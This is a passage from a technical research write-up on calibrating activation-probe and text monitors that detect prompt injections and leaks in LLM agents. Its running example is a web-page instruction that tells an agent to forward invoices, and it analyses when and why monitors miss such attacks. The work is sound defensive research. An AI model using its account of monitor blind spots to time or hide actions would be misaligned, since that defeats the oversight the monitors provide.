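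These results can coexist because AUROC compares every attack with every harmless case, while a strict threshold depends only on the highest harmless scores. Suppose 8% of harmless cases score above every attack and the other 92% score below every attack. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags at most 5% of harmless cases has to be higher than every attack's score, so it catches no attacks.

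Gao's threshold flagged none of the harmless test cases either, so it was stricter than the test required. A last-token probe at the 10% setting was too lenient, catching 20 of the 38 positive cases but raising false alarms in 18.7% of the harmless ones. Gao had set both thresholds on user tasks different from those in the test, and the scores shifted between the two. The study also had two fewer positive cases than the 40 Gao had required in advance.

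### What activations add to the text

Gao also makes a simple argument about what any activation probe can contribute. With fixed weights, the model computes its activations from the text and nothing else. If O is everything the model has read and A is an activation, then A = f(O), and any rule that uses A could use f(O) instead. Once an observer has the full text, the activation contains no additional information about what will happen:

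I(Y; A | O) = 0

Y is the outcome, and I is the information that A provides about Y when O is already known. The best possible text monitor is therefore at least as good as the best possible activation monitor. It may be much better than a final-token probe, because the text at token 3,000 is still available even if the last activation no longer encodes it.

The argument assumes a monitor with unlimited ability to process the text, and no real monitor has that. A small text classifier would have to learn from a few thousand examples what the model already computes with billions of parameters. Gao's own results show that this limit can matter. On a collection of high-stakes inputs, adding activations to a word-based monitor raised detection from 38% to 64% at the 5% setting. When the task was to predict refusals, activations raised detection from 61% to 72%, even though the text monitor already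 used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model.

The theorem also requires the text monitor to see the same text as the model. If the monitor cannot read the system prompt or the private reasoning, activations can provide information it lacks. Activations also take little extra compute to obtain. Saving one layer during normal processing added no measurable delay for a single request and a 0.067% delay for a batch of eight.

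### False alarms add up

Extra readings add false alarms in the same way that extra tokens do for maximum pooling. If each reading has a probability p of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in n readings is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With ten readings at 5%, this is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40.1%. The last column shows how strict each reading has to be to keep the total at 5%.

| Readings | At least one false alarm, at 5% each | Rate per reading for a total of 5% |
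|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 1.02% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 0.51% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 0.26% |

Readings from the same transcript are rarely independent. If they always agreed, taking ten readings would falsely flag no more transcripts than taking one. If each of n readings has a false-alarm rate of p, the chance of at least one false alarm lies between p and n times p. In Raghav's test, episodes in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 calls. Of these episodes, 59% had at least one false alarm, compared with the 69% expected if alarms were independent and had a 5% chance of occurring on each call.

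Whether that is acceptable depends on what an alarm does. The rate per call determines the workload if each alarm sends one call to a reviewer, but the rate per episode matters if an alarm stops the agent. Stopping 59% of the episodes in which the agent was resisting would make the system useless. Raghav also tried a threshold that flagged about one in twenty such episodes, but it caught only 26% of the leaking episodes by their first leak. A threshold chosen the same way on the training episodes failed because it flagged 29% of the resisting episodes in the test set.

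The direct remedy is to set the threshold on whole transcripts. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) raise an alarm the first time any score crosses a threshold. They choose the threshold from labelled outputs, counting at most one false alarm per output however many steps cross it, which automatically accounts for any dependence between steps. On mathematical problems, this rule flagged wrong solutions after about half the steps. More elaborate statistical tests caught more of them, but later.

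### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

A developer who sees no false alarms in 20 harmless transcripts cannot conclude that the false alarm rate is below 5%, because even if the true rate were 10%, there would be a 12% chance of seeing none.

Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. More than 5% of future harmless cases will score above it only if all m happened to come from the lower 95% of scores. The probability of that is at most 0.95^m, which first drops below 5% at m = 59. Certifying a 5% limit with 95% confidence therefore takes at least 59 harmless cases, and stricter limits take many more:

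| False-alarm limit | Harmless cases needed, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are minimums, and with only that many cases the developer must use the highest harmless score as the threshold. With 100 cases, the developer can use the second-highest score and still meet a 5% limit, and this lower threshold may catch more attacks. One of Gao's tests, on an agent that used a web browser, had only 23 independent harmless cases, so Gao set no threshold. The monitor had no false alarms in that test, but only because it could not raise an alarm.

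One method that Schirmer and colleagues tested needs fewer cases because it gives a weaker guarantee, limiting the false-alarm rate only on average over possible calibration sets. For a 5% limit it needs at least 19 harmless cases, but the threshold from any particular set may give a false-alarm rate above 5%.

Twenty readings from one transcript count as one case. The cases must also resemble the traffic that the monitor will be used on. Gao's last-token threshold for the 10% setting had a certified limit of 8.9%, but the rate on the test tasks was 18.7%. Certification also does not measure how many attacks the monitor catches; measuring that requires a separate set of attacked transcripts.

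### Three placements for the invoice instruction

For comparing placements, the evaluation in *PrefixGuard* (2026), a system that warns of failing agent runs, has suitable measures: the share of bad runs with an alert, how early the first alert comes, and the share of good runs with an alert. The following comparison applies them to the running example. All its inputs are assumed:

- The 40,000 tokens consist of 20 turns of 2,000 tokens, and the agent can act after each turn. The web page with the instruction is in the second turn, which ends at token 4,000.
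- Harmless scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and readings are independent.
- The instruction raises the score by 0.5 at token 40,000, by 3 at the end of its own turn, and by 5 in a 10-token average taken inside it.
- The running score is the highest such average so far, with the transcript treated as 4,000 separate windows.

The threshold that flags 5% of harmless transcripts is 1.6 for the single final reading, 2.8 for 20 readings and 4.2 for 4,000 windows.

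| Placement | Probe scores computed | Delay after the instruction ends | Injections missed, with 5% of harmless transcripts flagged | Harmless transcripts flagged, at 5% per reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One final reading | 1 | 36,960 tokens | 87% | 5% |
| One reading per turn | 20 | 960 tokens | 42% | 64% |
| Running 10-token average | 40,000 | None | 21% | Nearly 100% |

Compute hardly affects the choice. With 4,096 numbers per activation, the running score takes about 164 million multiplications, while an 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly 320 trillion to process the same transcript. Reviewing false alarms will take far more resources than computing the scores.

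The last two placements also differ less in delay than they appear to, because the model processes the web page in one pass before it writes anything. Both scores are therefore ready before the agent can act on the instruction. By the final reading, the agent has had 18 chances to forward the invoices.

The miss rates depend almost entirely on the assumed shifts. Because the running score has a stricter threshold than the per-turn reading, it needs a shift 1.4 standard deviations larger to match its miss rate. Real windows resemble their neighbours, which would lower that threshold. If the developer had trained the model to report injections, the shift at token 40,000 might also be 3. The final reading would then miss only 9%, fewer than either alternative, because it has just one chance to raise a false alarm. The alarm would still come after the agent's 18 chances to act.

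A developer who wants to stop the agent could combine the running score with a reading before each action. Suppose the action probe flags 5% of harmless calls and so, used alone, would stop 64% of harmless transcripts. If the probe can stop the agent only after the running score has flagged an injection, and the two kinds of false alarm are independent, the pair would stop 5% of that 64%, or about 3% of harmless transcripts. The running score catches 79% of injections and the action probe catches 82% of attempts to obey them, so together they would stop about 65% of those attempts.

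The independence assumption is doubtful here. Raghav required a probe and a text monitor to agree about the same input, and the pair caught no more leaks than the probe alone when both setups stopped the same share of episodes. The injection log is more likely to help because it records what was on a web page many turns earlier, and the activation before the action may no longer contain that information.
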